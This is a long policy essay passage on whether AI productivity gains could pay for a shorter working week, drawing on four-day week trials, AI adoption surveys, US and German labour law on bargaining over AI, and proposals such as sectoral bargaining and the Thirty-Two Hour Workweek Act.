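A shorter week avoids part of the trouble with a savings formula, because hours are easy to count. The usual target is 32 hours over four days at the pay of a 40-hour week. Hourly pay then rises by 25%, so output per hour must also rise by 25% for each piece of work to cost the same. AI would therefore have to save eight hours out of every 40. In 2024, Danish chatbot users reported saving a little under 3% of their working time, or about an hour in a 40-hour week.

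The table shows how long the week would be if output stayed the same and workers took all the time saved as time off. The last column assumes that output per hour grows by 2% a year, the long-run average, and that nobody gets a real raise in the meantime.

| Share of hours saved | Length of the week | Rise in output per hour | Years needed at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38.8 hours | 3.1% | 1.5 |
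| 10% (the example office) | 36 hours | 11.1% | 5.3 |
| 20% | 32 hours | 25% | 11.3 |
| 40% | 24 hours | 66.7% | 25.8 |

These savings apply to the whole job. If AI helps with only half of a person's tasks, it has to cut the time those tasks take by 40% to free one day a week.

### What the trials found

Some companies have moved to a four-day week without waiting for AI. New Labor Forum's *The Four-Day Workweek* describes an eight-week experiment in 2018 at Perpetual Guardian, a New Zealand finance company. Its founder, Andrew Barnes, offered staff a 32-hour week at full pay if they did as much work as before. Later trials mostly copied these terms under the name 100-80-100, meaning 100% of the pay for 80% of the time and 100% of the output.

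The largest study of such trials, *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025), covers 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Each organisation spent about eight weeks cutting needless meetings and other low-value work, then ran the new schedule for six months. Staff answered the same questions before and after. Their working week fell by about five hours, and average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a five-point scale. At 12 comparison firms, where 285 employees answered the surveys, hours hardly changed and well-being did not improve. Better sleep and a stronger sense of being able to do the job largely explain the gains, according to *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025).

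A cut of five hours is well short of the eight that a 32-hour week requires. Going from 40 hours to 35 takes 14% more output per hour, so even if every organisation kept its output level, the trials are evidence for a gain of 14%, not 25%. Economists at Duke University arrived at a cut of the same size by another route. They put the optimal week at about 37 hours, roughly five fewer than full-time workers typically report, according to Broderick (2026), in *What's the ideal workweek?*

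*Nature Human Behaviour* rejected the first version of the trial study in March 2024 and later published the peer-review file. Three of the four referees objected that the study had no control group. Fan and colleagues appealed and added the 12 comparison firms, which had attended an information session about the trials but had not joined one. Employees at these firms did not know that the surveys were related to four-day weeks. One referee still thought the group was very small, at about a tenth of the participants, and noted that its data came later than most of the trial data. According to New Atlas, all 12 firms were American, and nonprofits and social services were overrepresented. A change in mood among British or Australian office workers could therefore still be mistaken for an effect of the shorter week.

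The referees also worried that staff would exaggerate the scheme's benefits to keep it. Fan and colleagues replied that satisfaction with time rose by two points on a scale from 0 to 10, while satisfaction with finances, relationships and life as a whole rose by only 0.5 to 0.8. They would not expect that pattern from people inflating every answer. But somebody who wants to keep a free day might well exaggerate most about time. They had a better answer to the charge that six months was too short. More than 90% of the organisations kept the schedule, and well-being at those organisations was still high a year after the start.

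They conceded that their estimates are probably too high for companies in general, because every firm in the trials had volunteered.

### Did output hold up?

The study did not measure output, which is what an employer would most want to know. Fan told Scientific American (*The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*) that more than 90% of the companies had kept the four-day week, and took this as a sign that they were not worried about profits. This is some evidence, because a firm would lose money if it were mistaken. But a firm may also keep the policy because it helps with recruitment, or because managers dread telling staff to return to five days.

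One referee doubted that "working smarter" could make up for eight lost hours and suspected that firms had hired more people. Fan and colleagues replied that hiring had fallen on average, probably because fewer people resigned. Goldberg (2025), in *Book Review*, reports that employers in the wider set of trials rated the effect on productivity and performance at 7.3 out of 10.

The few financial figures are favourable but hard to interpret. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) describes a six-month trial of more than 900 workers at 33 businesses. Those that supplied data reported that revenue rose 8% during the trial and was 38% higher than in the same period a year earlier. But many businesses were then recovering from the pandemic, prices were rising quickly, and the trial had no comparison group. Microsoft's Japanese branch reported a 40% rise in productivity on a four-day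 schedule, but it also capped meetings at 30 minutes and five people, which it could have done in a five-day week.

Fan and colleagues want a trial that assigns firms to a shorter week at random, but told the referees that companies willing to accept random assignment are extremely difficult to find. Organisers could get most of the benefit of such a trial by choosing at random which volunteer firms start now and which start six months later. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of the shorter week from changes that would have happened over that time anyway, but it would not show what happens at firms that never wanted to take part.

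### Pilots in Europe

The British pilot began in June 2022 with 61 organisations, which committed to cutting hours by 20% for all staff with no fall in wages, according to *Working a four-day week boosts employee well-being while preserving productivity*. The pilot's organisers reported that 56 of the organisations planned to continue after six months and that at least 54 still had the policy a year later. Schor's team surveyed the staff in this pilot too, so it does not independently confirm the larger study.

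In Portugal, a government-backed pilot followed 41 companies in 2023. Average hours fell by about 13%, much as in the larger study, and only four companies went back to five days. In Germany, 45 organisations took part in a pilot in 2024. Revenue and profit stayed roughly level, and a little over 70% of the organisations wanted to continue, well below the British rate.

Iceland's trials matter most for bargaining because unions used the results in national contract talks. Between 2015 and 2019, the city of Reykjavik and the national government moved about 2,500 public employees from a 40-hour week to one of 35 or 36 hours without cutting their pay. By 2021, union agreements had given 86% of the workforce shorter hours or the right to negotiate them. Many of the private-sector agreements shortened the week by less than an hour, though newspapers abroad often described the change as a four-day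 week. Around 90% of Iceland's employees are union members, the highest rate in the rich world, so unions could use a result from a few public offices to negotiate for most workers within two years.

The best data on services come from South Cambridgeshire, an English district council that put its desk staff on 32 hours at full pay in 2023 and later included refuse crews. Independent researchers compared its performance measures, such as the time taken to decide planning applications, with those from earlier years. Most measures improved or held steady, while a few in housing got worse. Fewer staff left, and the council spent less on agency workers. Ministers told it to stop, arguing that taxpayers were paying for five days of work, but councillors voted in 2025 to make the arrangement permanent. These records are stronger evidence than surveys because staff could not improve them just by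 giving higher ratings. Part of the improvement may come from filling vacancies that neighbouring councils now struggle to fill, an advantage that would disappear if every council offered four days.

Meeropol (2026) reports from Schor's research that 20 organisations, about 10% of those studied, had given up the four-day week within a year. World Economic Forum (2025) names the payments company Bolt and the web-hosting firm Krystal among employers that went back. The dropout rate would probably be higher among firms that adopted a four-day week because a law or a union required it. The World Economic Forum also reports that 2.7 million UK workers, almost 11% of the workforce, say they work four days, but some may work longer days or earn less.

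### Jobs where somebody has to be there

An office can save time by cutting meetings, but a hospital ward has to be staffed every day. Keeping one nurse on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is the work of 4.2 nurses on 40 hours or 5.25 on 32. If weekly pay stays the same, the ward's wage bill rises by 25%. AI that writes up patients' notes may give each nurse more time with patients, but the ward still needs a nurse on duty for all 168 hours.

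Fan and colleagues argue that services like these gain in another way, by losing fewer staff. Suppose a fifth of a ward's nurses leave each year and replacing each one costs half a year's pay. If the shorter week stopped every departure, it would save 10% of the wage bill, far less than the extra 25%. In Iceland, the state had to pay for more staff in hospitals and other shift-based services.

Factories with machine-paced lines have the same problem. Meeropol, an economist sympathetic to a four-day week, expects that a factory with a traditional assembly line would have to hire extra people to cover the additional day off. At the London brewery Pressure Drop, one of the manual workplaces in Schor's book, the owners found that people worked slightly faster but that most of the savings came from reorganising the work. A moving line, unlike brewing, has few gaps to reorganise.

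Schor considers a 32-hour week viable in every sector. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *32-Hour Workweek*, she points to successes in restaurants and argues that manufacturing, where many people work 12-hour shifts, needs shorter hours most. Early and Gordon, writing from the union side in *A 4-Day Work Week Sounds Great. How Do We Get One?*, reply that non-union professional and technology firms are over-represented among the companies that have adopted the schedule. They add that nurses on a compressed week often work 12-hour shifts plus compulsory overtime. Offices can often maintain cover by staggering days off or keeping a few people available, as many firms did in the pilots that Boston College describes. Even a customer-service department might manage a four-day week if AI can answer routine calls on the fifth day. But AI currently frees the least time in the jobs where people most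 need to be present.

### Adding AI to a reorganised week

The trials suggest that an office could reach 32 hours without waiting for AI to save a fifth of all work. In the example office, the AI tool cuts the hours needed from 4,000 to 3,600. If dropping meetings and low-value tasks then raised output per hour by 14%, as the trials would imply if output held steady, the same work would take 3,150 hours, or 31.5 hours each for 100 people. Neither change would be enough alone. If AI saved only 3% of hours, as in Denmark, the two changes together would bring the office down to about 34 hours each.

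Adding the time saved by AI to the time saved by reorganising work assumes that they save different hours. A tool that summarises meetings saves no time on meetings that have already been cut. Both may also draw on the same slack in the working day. In a 2018 survey of 3,000 employees in eight countries, led by Schawbel, 45% believed they could finish their tasks in five hours a day if they were not interrupted. If AI users fill their quiet moments with more prompts and extra projects, as staff did at the technology company that Xingqi Maggie Ye observed, an employer who reorganises the work later will find less time to cut.

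Neither saving goes to workers automatically. An employer who finds that 79 people can do the work of 100 can also employ 79 people.

### The 35 million estimate

Schor estimated in 2026, for the University of Massachusetts Amherst's Political Economy Research Institute, that productivity gains from AI could let 35 million US workers move to a 32-hour week within a decade. Sataua reports that this would be 28% of the workforce. Both figures also appear in work by Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023) for Autonomy, a British think tank that favours shorter hours, so Schor's estimate probably comes from that work.

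Garcia and colleagues built on existing analyses of how large language models might affect different jobs. In one scenario, 35 million people, or 28% of the labour market, work in jobs where the gains from AI are large enough by 2033 to fund a 20% cut in hours with no loss of pay. In the other, 128 million people, or 71%, can cut their week by a tenth because productivity rises by at least 10%. The two percentages are inconsistent, because they imply labour markets of 125 million and 180 million people. The United States has about 160 million people in work, so 35 million would be closer to 22%.

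More important, the first scenario assumes that workers receive the whole gain and take all of it as time off, which no data on AI can test. The 35 million is therefore an estimate of how many people could have a four-day week if employers agreed to it, and is little guide to how many will. The technical side of the estimate may even be too low, since AI agents in late 2026 can do far more than the models of 2023.

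Employers could instead employ fewer people. A fifth of the hours worked by 35 million people is equivalent to seven million full-time jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, reports an economist's argument that 40% unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing, since either one removes two-fifths of the hours worked. The arithmetic is right, but the two are very different for the people involved, and employers have a strong reason to prefer cutting jobs. If a better tool saved the example office 20% of its hours for the same $2,000 fee, the firm would be $22,000 a week better off with 80 staff on 40 hours, but $2,000 worse off with 100 staff on 32 hours at full pay. A union that wants the four-day week is therefore asking the firm to give up $24,000 a week compared with cutting jobs.

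In the bargaining formula, that means power of slightly more than 1 over the gain from AI, compared with about 0.3 for workers at US firms with valuable new patents. A more plausible compromise is to keep 89 people on 36 hours at the old weekly pay. The work would still get done, and the firm would be $11,200 a week better off. If the other 11 people left voluntarily over a year or two, nobody would have to lose their job.

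American experience since the 1970s also makes a full cut to 32 hours look unlikely. In *AI's Potential to Support Patients, Workers, Children and Families*, Schor (2025) told a Senate committee that the United States has used less than 8% of its productivity growth since 1973 to reduce hours, against 25% to 38% in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France. At the American rate, a 25% rise in output per hour would shorten a 40-hour week by about 40 minutes, and reaching 32 hours would take about a sixteenfold rise. If one-third of the growth went to shorter hours, which is within the European range, the same 25% rise would shorten the week by nearly three hours.

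Schor concludes that a 32-hour week will not come without government help. She testified that most companies can bring in AI without involving workers or sharing the gains, and that large productivity gains will lead to layoffs if hours stay where they are. The economist Dean Baker also sees shorter hours as a remedy but doubts the gains will be that large. In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (2026), he writes that careful studies project gains no larger than those of the 1990s technology boom, and that shorter weeks and years can prevent mass job loss if the gains turn out much larger.

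Employers' main objection is cost. Mark Dixon, chief executive of the office-space company IWG, whom Schawbel quotes, argues that businesses cannot afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours and cannot pass the difference on to customers, so the time AI frees will go into new work. Schawbel, who has studied the four-day week for seven years and favours it, expects the same. The argument is strong for a single firm whose rivals rent the same tool. It is much weaker when a sectoral agreement or a law binds all the rivals, or when the firm's customers care more about quality than price.

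Workers would also have to choose time over money, and the evidence on whether they would is mixed. In the 33-business trial, 42% of employees wanted a raise of 26% to 50% before they would return to five days, and another 13% would not return for any amount. Going from 32 hours back to 40 takes a 25% raise just to keep hourly pay the same, so more than half valued the free day at more than their hourly wage. But they had already had that day off for months without losing pay. Kellogg's workers, who had to give up income for their six-hour day, gradually voted to go back to eight.

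### Agreements that link hours to output or AI

A few employers have tied a shorter week to AI. In 2025 the chief executive of Convictional, a small software company, gave staff Fridays off and credited AI with making it possible. One person's decision at a small firm is easy to reverse, and large employers have made no comparable commitments. Some of their executives do predict a shorter week within decades, including Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase, who expects a week of three and a half or four days.

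Staff at the fundraising website Kickstarter have a union contract on hours, and they went on strike in 2025 to defend it. Labor Notes' *Labor's Answer to A.I.?* quotes the clause, under which the 32-hour week "is premised on" full pay, 80% of the time and "still achieving 100 percent productivity". This protects the employer if output falls, but it protects workers less well if AI lets them produce much more, because the clause as quoted does not define 100%. A manager could raise the target each year, and staff would have to work harder in the same 32 hours. A union could prevent this by writing the current workload into the agreement, for example as the number of cases each person closes in a month. The agreement could also require hours to fall again once the same workload takes less time.

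Such a clause would also give workers less reason to hide the time AI saves them. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) reports advocates' argument that workers who get some of the time back will welcome AI and look for creative ways to use it. No trial has tested this claim, but if a promise of shorter hours led staff to reveal savings they would otherwise hide, the firm could share those savings and still gain. In the example office, suppose staff are quietly saving 5% of their hours and the firm gets nothing. An agreement to split the saving equally would give everyone a 39-hour week, and the firm would get the other 100 hours a week, worth $3,000.

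## Can bargaining keep pace with AI deployment?

Union contracts in North America often last three years or more, and a clause on hours or workload binds both sides until the contract expires. In 2023, 21% of US employees used AI at work at least occasionally, according to a Gallup poll reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By the time a three-year contract signed that autumn expired, the share was above 50%.

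### Adoption and the contract calendar

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026. About 32% used it at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put the figures a year earlier at 45%, 23% and 10%.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses instead of workers and finds lower rates of AI use. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% did in late 2025. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function. On that question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page where the consultancy Kent Applied tracks the survey. Most of the rise came after early May, as the share was between 17% and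 20% from December until then, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

These averages give a two-person shop the same weight as a bank. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the bureau's data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 staff used AI by October. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a higher figure for all firms, with more than half paying for an AI product by September, but it uses payments data from the corporate-card company Ramp, whose customers are probably keener on new software than most firms.

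AI models change even faster than their use spreads. Willison used GPT-5 to chart Census data in September 2025, then drew the same chart with GPT-6 Astra 14 months later. A union that had negotiated over GPT-5 would by then have been bound by terms written for a tool its members no longer used.

Unions and employers often take months to reach an agreement. At Kaiser Permanente, the last round of talks took ten months from the start of the AI discussions to the final pay deal. Newly organised US workers usually wait longer. The average time to a first contract was 465 days, or about 15 months, according to a widely cited 2022 calculation. At that pace, workers who vote for a union in January 2027 would get their first contract, and any clause on AI in it, in April 2028.

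### Who is at the table

Most US workers have no contract at all. The table gives rounded figures from the OECD and national statistics, mostly for 2019 to 2024.

| | Union members | Covered by a collective agreement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 11% |
| United Kingdom | 22% | 27% (2019) |
| Germany | about 15% | 49% |
| Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden | 50% to 70% | 70% to 90% |
| OECD average | 15% | 34% |

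American unions are also weakest in the industries that use AI most. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services use AI daily, compared with 8% to 17% in the other seven industries it reports. About 1% to 2% of workers in US finance and professional services belong to a union, against about 32% in the public sector, where teachers and local government staff have long had contracts. The Danish accountants and developers whose pay hardly moved were much more likely than their American counterparts to have a union, so coverage alone does not give workers a share of the gains.

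Unions have won most where they already organise much of an industry. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that observers think UNITE HERE has an easier time in casinos for this reason. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Bloomberg Government that without a law unions must work "contract by contract, court by court".

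### What US employers have to bargain over

A unionised employer in the United States must bargain in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions, including changes it wants to make during a contract. Lawyers distinguish between bargaining over whether the employer makes a change (decision bargaining) and bargaining over what happens to staff afterwards, such as severance pay or the order of layoffs (effects bargaining). In either case, the employer doesn't have to reach agreement, and it can usually go ahead after a genuine deadlock.

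Employers must bargain over the effects of almost any change that eliminates jobs. In two cases, the Supreme Court set out when they must also bargain over the decision itself. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a paper company dismissed its maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work. The court held that it should have bargained first, because its business had not changed and it was trying to cut labour costs. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company gave up its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff there. The court held that closing part of a business was a decision for management, although the company still had to bargain over the effects. Three years later, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, ruled that the duty to bargain over a decision depends on whether it is based on labour costs or on a change in the nature or direction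 of the business.

If an office rents an AI tool to do the same work with 90 people instead of 100, the case looks like Fibreboard. If it uses AI to sell clients a service it never offered before, the case looks more like First National. Many firms will do both at once, and the employer knows its motives far better than the union does. The board has not ruled on layoffs caused by AI. In two early cases it made employers bargain before automating printing work, but both came before First National was decided in 1981.

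One proposal would require employers to bargain when introducing AI leads directly to layoffs, unless they could show that labour costs played no part. This would be easier to apply than a test of the employer's motive, but an employer could avoid bargaining by not replacing people who leave, which is how many offices would shrink anyway.

A union that bargains only over effects is in a weak position. By the time talks start, the employer has bought the tool and chosen the ten jobs, so the union can ask for severance or retraining but has little to withhold. It is unlikely to win much of the $10,000 a week.

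A union may also have signed away the right to bargain. Many contracts contain a management-rights clause, which leaves certain decisions to the employer. Since a board ruling in December 2024, such a clause removes the duty to bargain only if the union clearly and unmistakably gave up that specific right, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024). Under the previous standard, set in 2019, the contract's plain terms only had to cover the change, according to the NLRB. If the office's contract allows management to "introduce new methods and equipment", the employer could probably have installed the AI tool without talks under the 2019 standard, but now it probably has to give notice and bargain.

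The current standard may not last. For most of 2025 the board had too few members to issue decisions, and it regained a quorum only in January 2026. In August the Senate confirmed two nominees, giving Republicans enough votes to undo earlier rulings (Wiessner, 2026, *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*, Reuters). By custom, the board overturns a precedent only with three votes, and Republicans now hold a 3–1 majority, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026). Later that month the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, asked for a return to the 2019 standard.

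Carey (2026), in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, also objects to rulings that make employers bargain over every issue before a change, arguing that they slow down contracts. The first precedent the board's new majority overturned, in September, concerned workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that the existing bargaining rules apply until the board changes them too.

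Employers risk little by breaking bargaining rules. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026) reports that in February the National Labor Relations Board declined to make employers compensate workers for unlawfully refusing to bargain while they contest a union's election victory. An employer can install any software it chooses during that time. Unions now have a reason to avoid test cases, because a loss would set a precedent for everyone, and some have withdrawn theirs.

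### Consent in Germany and new rules from the EU

A German works council can withhold consent to monitoring software without proving why the employer wants it. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The procedure can take months, but neither side can block it forever. Since 2021 the law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, so the employer cannot dispute the need and has to pay the expert's fees.

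These rights have gaps. Works councils represent only about two in five private-sector workers. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser. The employer could not see what they did in those accounts, so the rule on monitoring did not apply. A council therefore has more control over a system the firm installs than over a chatbot that employees use through their own accounts.

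The EU's newest rules on algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, rates or disciplines workers, are in the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive bans dismissal by algorithm alone, requires human oversight, and gives workers' representatives a right to information, consultation and expert help. The AI Act applies beyond app work and requires employers to tell staff and their representatives before using high-risk AI on them, such as software that ranks job applicants or evaluates performance. That duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027. The European Parliament has asked the Commission for a law on algorithmic management that would cover all workers. None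 of these rules requires employers to negotiate over savings from AI.

### Employers who refuse

Some employers argue that AI changes too quickly to put in a contract. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes talks that began in October 2025 at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, a Canadian college whose faculty and staff union has 1,800 members. The union asked for AI to be included in the contract's existing article on technological change, a joint committee, and disclosure of AI surveillance with human review of hiring and disciplinary decisions. Chris Hudson, the college's vice-president for people, told Phan Nay that the pace of change makes it "impractical" to agree on wording, and that the college already has an AI council made up of its own leaders. The union was unpersuaded, but AI was not its top priority, and it settled in May without any of these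 terms.

The British Columbia Federation of Labour has heard of similar refusals in talks for longshore workers, health-care staff and teachers. The teachers' union asked only for a committee to discuss AI, and its representative said the employer would not even talk about it.

Hudson has a point that detailed wording can go out of date quickly. In October 2026, after an executive order, the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they use artificial intelligence and began asking about "Super Intelligence". A contract that relied on a list of product names would become outdated at least as fast. But the pace of change does not explain the refusal to agree to a committee, which needs no definition of AI and can change its agenda every month.

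Film workers in the same province show that such wording can last. Local 891 of the stage and screen union IATSE has a contract that defines AI, requires consultation before the employer deploys a tool, and protects staff from liability if a tool they were told to use infringes copyright. Much of the wording comes from 2023 US film contracts. Crystal Braunwarth, who represents the local, says the wording "holds up" but needs a revamp.

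Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes an arbitration award covering 14,000 staff at 57 Ontario hospitals. Their union wanted notice whenever a hospital anticipated using AI. On 17 August 2026, the three arbitrators rejected the proposal because they considered the existing article on technological change broad enough to cover AI. If they are right, the union lost little beyond early warning, since it can already demand talks when AI changes members' jobs. The award came more than 16 months into a two-year agreement, so the union can raise the matter again soon after the agreement ends in March 2027.

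Other employers have agreed to AI protections. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pennsylvania won them in a new contract this autumn, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

### What a delay costs

Employers' best argument against bargaining before deployment is that waiting costs money. In the example office, a 120-day procedure like the one in the Atlantic ports would cost about $171,000 in lost savings. The first months may also be the most profitable, before competition passes much of the gain to customers. Meanwhile, a non-union rival can rent the same tool and cut its prices, and if the office loses clients as a result, its staff are also worse off. Companies therefore want contracts that let them make decisions about AI as it changes, management lawyers told Bloomberg Government. One of the lawyers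 added that companies would still have to give notice and discuss the effects.

These costs are large only if buying the software quickly leads to savings, and at most firms it has not. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. Postponing a gain of that size by four months would cost a firm less than half a percent of one year's output.

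Organisations may change slowly even when AI models improve quickly. Using Census data, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI around the end of 2025. Of those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. In Gallup's surveys, only 14% of employees at organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Tabarrok notes that 95.7% of firms reported no effect on their headcount in the winter of 2025–26, close to the 94.6% of two years earlier, although many more firms were using AI by then. On this view, unions have time because the gains they want to share will arrive over several contract rounds.

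I put limited weight on those averages because many of the answers date from before the AI agents of late 2026, and small firms without unions dominate the Census counts. Large firms are further ahead, and a single department can change in months even if the rest of the company does not. Employers also decide some things, such as whether to replace people who leave, before there is any gain to measure. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to rise by 0.5%. Workers who expect more jobs may not make AI a priority, and then their union will trade the issue away, as the one at the college did.

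### Clauses for software that keeps changing

A reopener allows one side to renegotiate part of a contract before it expires. Ontario hospital staff have used one successfully. While a provincial law capped their raises, their union, OPSEU/SEFPO, negotiated the right to reopen wages if a court struck the law down. A court did, and the union says an arbitrator then awarded more money. The reopener worked partly because nobody could dispute whether the condition had been met, and partly because an arbitrator could impose a result. Without arbitration or the right to strike, a reopener only obliges the employer to meet with the union. A reopener triggered by "significant" new AI would leave both sides arguing over what counts as significant before they could negotiate money.

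Standing committees meet regularly, so the parties don't have to decide when to start talks. Kaiser's new task force will be able to discuss a tool between contracts but not stop one. Regular meetings can lapse, as many Norwegian stewards have found. A committee is most useful when it gets regular figures on staffing and workload and its members have paid time to study them.

Advance notice worked for the casino workers, who usually faced a visible machine with a delivery date. AI often arrives as a new feature in software the employer already rents. A duty to report only purchases would miss these updates, and the Atlantic dockworkers' contract may have this gap. A duty to report every use would overwhelm the union with notices about minor tools such as spell-checkers. The Canadian Union of Public Employees advises its locals not to rely on a single AI clause. It wants them to review the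 whole contract, including rules against contracting out, so that those rules also stop employers from giving members' work to AI.

A contract can also tie obligations to results instead of tools, requiring talks or a payment when staffing, output per person or the pace of work changes by an agreed amount, whatever the cause. Such a clause needs no definition of AI and still applies however often the tools are updated. Its main drawback is that it takes effect only after the change, so it cannot keep out a tool that harms patients or records private conversations. Bans and notice requirements suit those risks better.

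In the example office, the two sides could agree to negotiate over the savings once staffing falls 5% below its level at signing. If ten people leave over a year and the firm replaces none of them, talks would start after about six months, with five of the jobs still left to bargain over. A slump in orders could trigger the same clause when there is no gain to share. The contract could prevent this by starting talks only if the office is also handling at least as much work as before, which it can check from its own records.

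## What could reach workers who have no union contract?

Nearly nine in ten US workers have no collective agreement, so a union contract's clause on AI doesn't cover them. Several proposals from 2026 would reach at least some of these workers. Think tanks close to unions want industry-wide bargaining, and some members of Congress want a shorter legal working week. Others want taxes on AI companies or a public stake in them, an idea that OpenAI partly supports. Employers can also offer profit-sharing or company shares, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

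### The PRO Act

American unions' main demand is the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*, it would protect people from retaliation for trying to form a union, penalise companies and their officers for breaking labour law, and change the rules on who counts as an independent contractor. First contracts now take well over a year on average. To limit stalling, the Act would let either side call in a mediator if talks produced no first contract within 90 days, and after another 30 days an arbitration panel could set terms for two years.

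Employers object that an arbitrator who bears none of the costs could set their wage bill, and that the contractor rules would hurt firms that rely on freelancers or franchises. The House of Representatives passed the act in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never did.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* renewed the case for the act on 30 November 2026. The institute, which gets part of its money from unions, published the paper with the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. In May, institute staff had argued that blaming AI for inequality distracts from excess employer power (Economic Policy Institute, 2026). An earlier institute paper, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, suggests the smaller step of clarifying workers' right to bargain about AI. That could settle whether an employer must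 negotiate before AI replaces staff or only afterwards.

Even with the act, workers would usually have to organise one employer at a time. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) points out that unions are weak in the sectors most exposed to AI. A new union in one law firm would bargain with an employer whose rivals rent the same tools and have no obligation to share the gains with their staff.

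### Standards for a whole industry

Sectoral bargaining would put those rivals under the same terms. *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, published in October by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that high union membership alone is sometimes not enough to protect workers. American unions used to get a similar result without a law. According to an Economic Policy Institute guide, they signed contracts with an industry's large employers, and non-union firms then raised pay to keep up.

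A standards board is a weaker version that a state can set up by itself. Representatives of workers and employers propose minimum terms, and the state makes them binding on the whole industry. CWA (2026) has circulated a draft state law of this kind, whose minimums would apply alongside ordinary union contracts. The draft includes a statement that the state intends to displace competition in the labour market and will actively supervise the process. This wording matters because rival firms that agree on wages can break antitrust law, and courts exempt such agreements only where a state has clearly authorised and supervised them.

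In the best-known test of sectoral wage-setting, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour in April 2024 and gave a council of workers and employers the power to propose later increases. Reich and Sosinskiy (2024), in *Sectoral Wage-Setting in California*, found higher pay, slightly higher prices and no job losses. Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025), in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, reached a median estimate of about 18,000 jobs lost. Legislators set the $20 wage after unions and the chains reached a deal, so these studies are better evidence about the effects of a high wage floor than about wage-setting by a council.

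Other countries have extended agreements to whole industries for decades. *30,000 Minimum Wages* (Martins, 2021) found that an extension in Portugal raised the pay of workers who kept their jobs but cut employment in the sector by about 2%, mostly because firms hired less. Small firms cut employment more. *High Unemployment Yet Few Small Firms* (Magruder, 2012) estimated a loss of 8% to 13% in South African industries, again concentrated in small firms. These studies support employers' main objection, that large companies and unions can agree on wages that their smaller rivals cannot pay. An extension could avoid some of this damage by setting rules on notice, severance or monitoring, which cost a small firm less than a high wage.

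Boards have so far covered jobs such as fast food and home care, where pay is low and AI saves little time. A wage floor of $20 would give nothing to the example office, where everyone earns $30. To share gains there, a board would have to set a pay scale for each occupation, as Norwegian agreements do, or raise minimum pay each year in line with productivity. A change of government can also end a new system quickly. New Zealand's parliament passed a law on industry-wide fair pay agreements in 2022, and a new government repealed it in December 2023, before anyone had concluded one.

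### A 32-hour standard week

The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act would lower the overtime threshold, which the 1938 Act and its phase-in left at 40 hours, but would not cap hours. Sanders and Takano reintroduced it on 8 September 2026, and the House version went to a committee the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10323* (2026). Under the 2024 text, the U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, the threshold first drops at least 180 days after enactment, and the other cuts follow a year apart. Sataua describes a similar schedule for the new version. The table applies the schedule to a worker in the example office who earns $1,200 a week.

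| Earliest date after enactment | Standard week | Hourly pay at the same weekly pay | Rise in output per hour that keeps labour costs level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38 hours | $31.58 | 5.3% |
| 1.5 years | 36 hours | $33.33 | 11.1% |
| 2.5 years | 34 hours | $35.29 | 17.6% |
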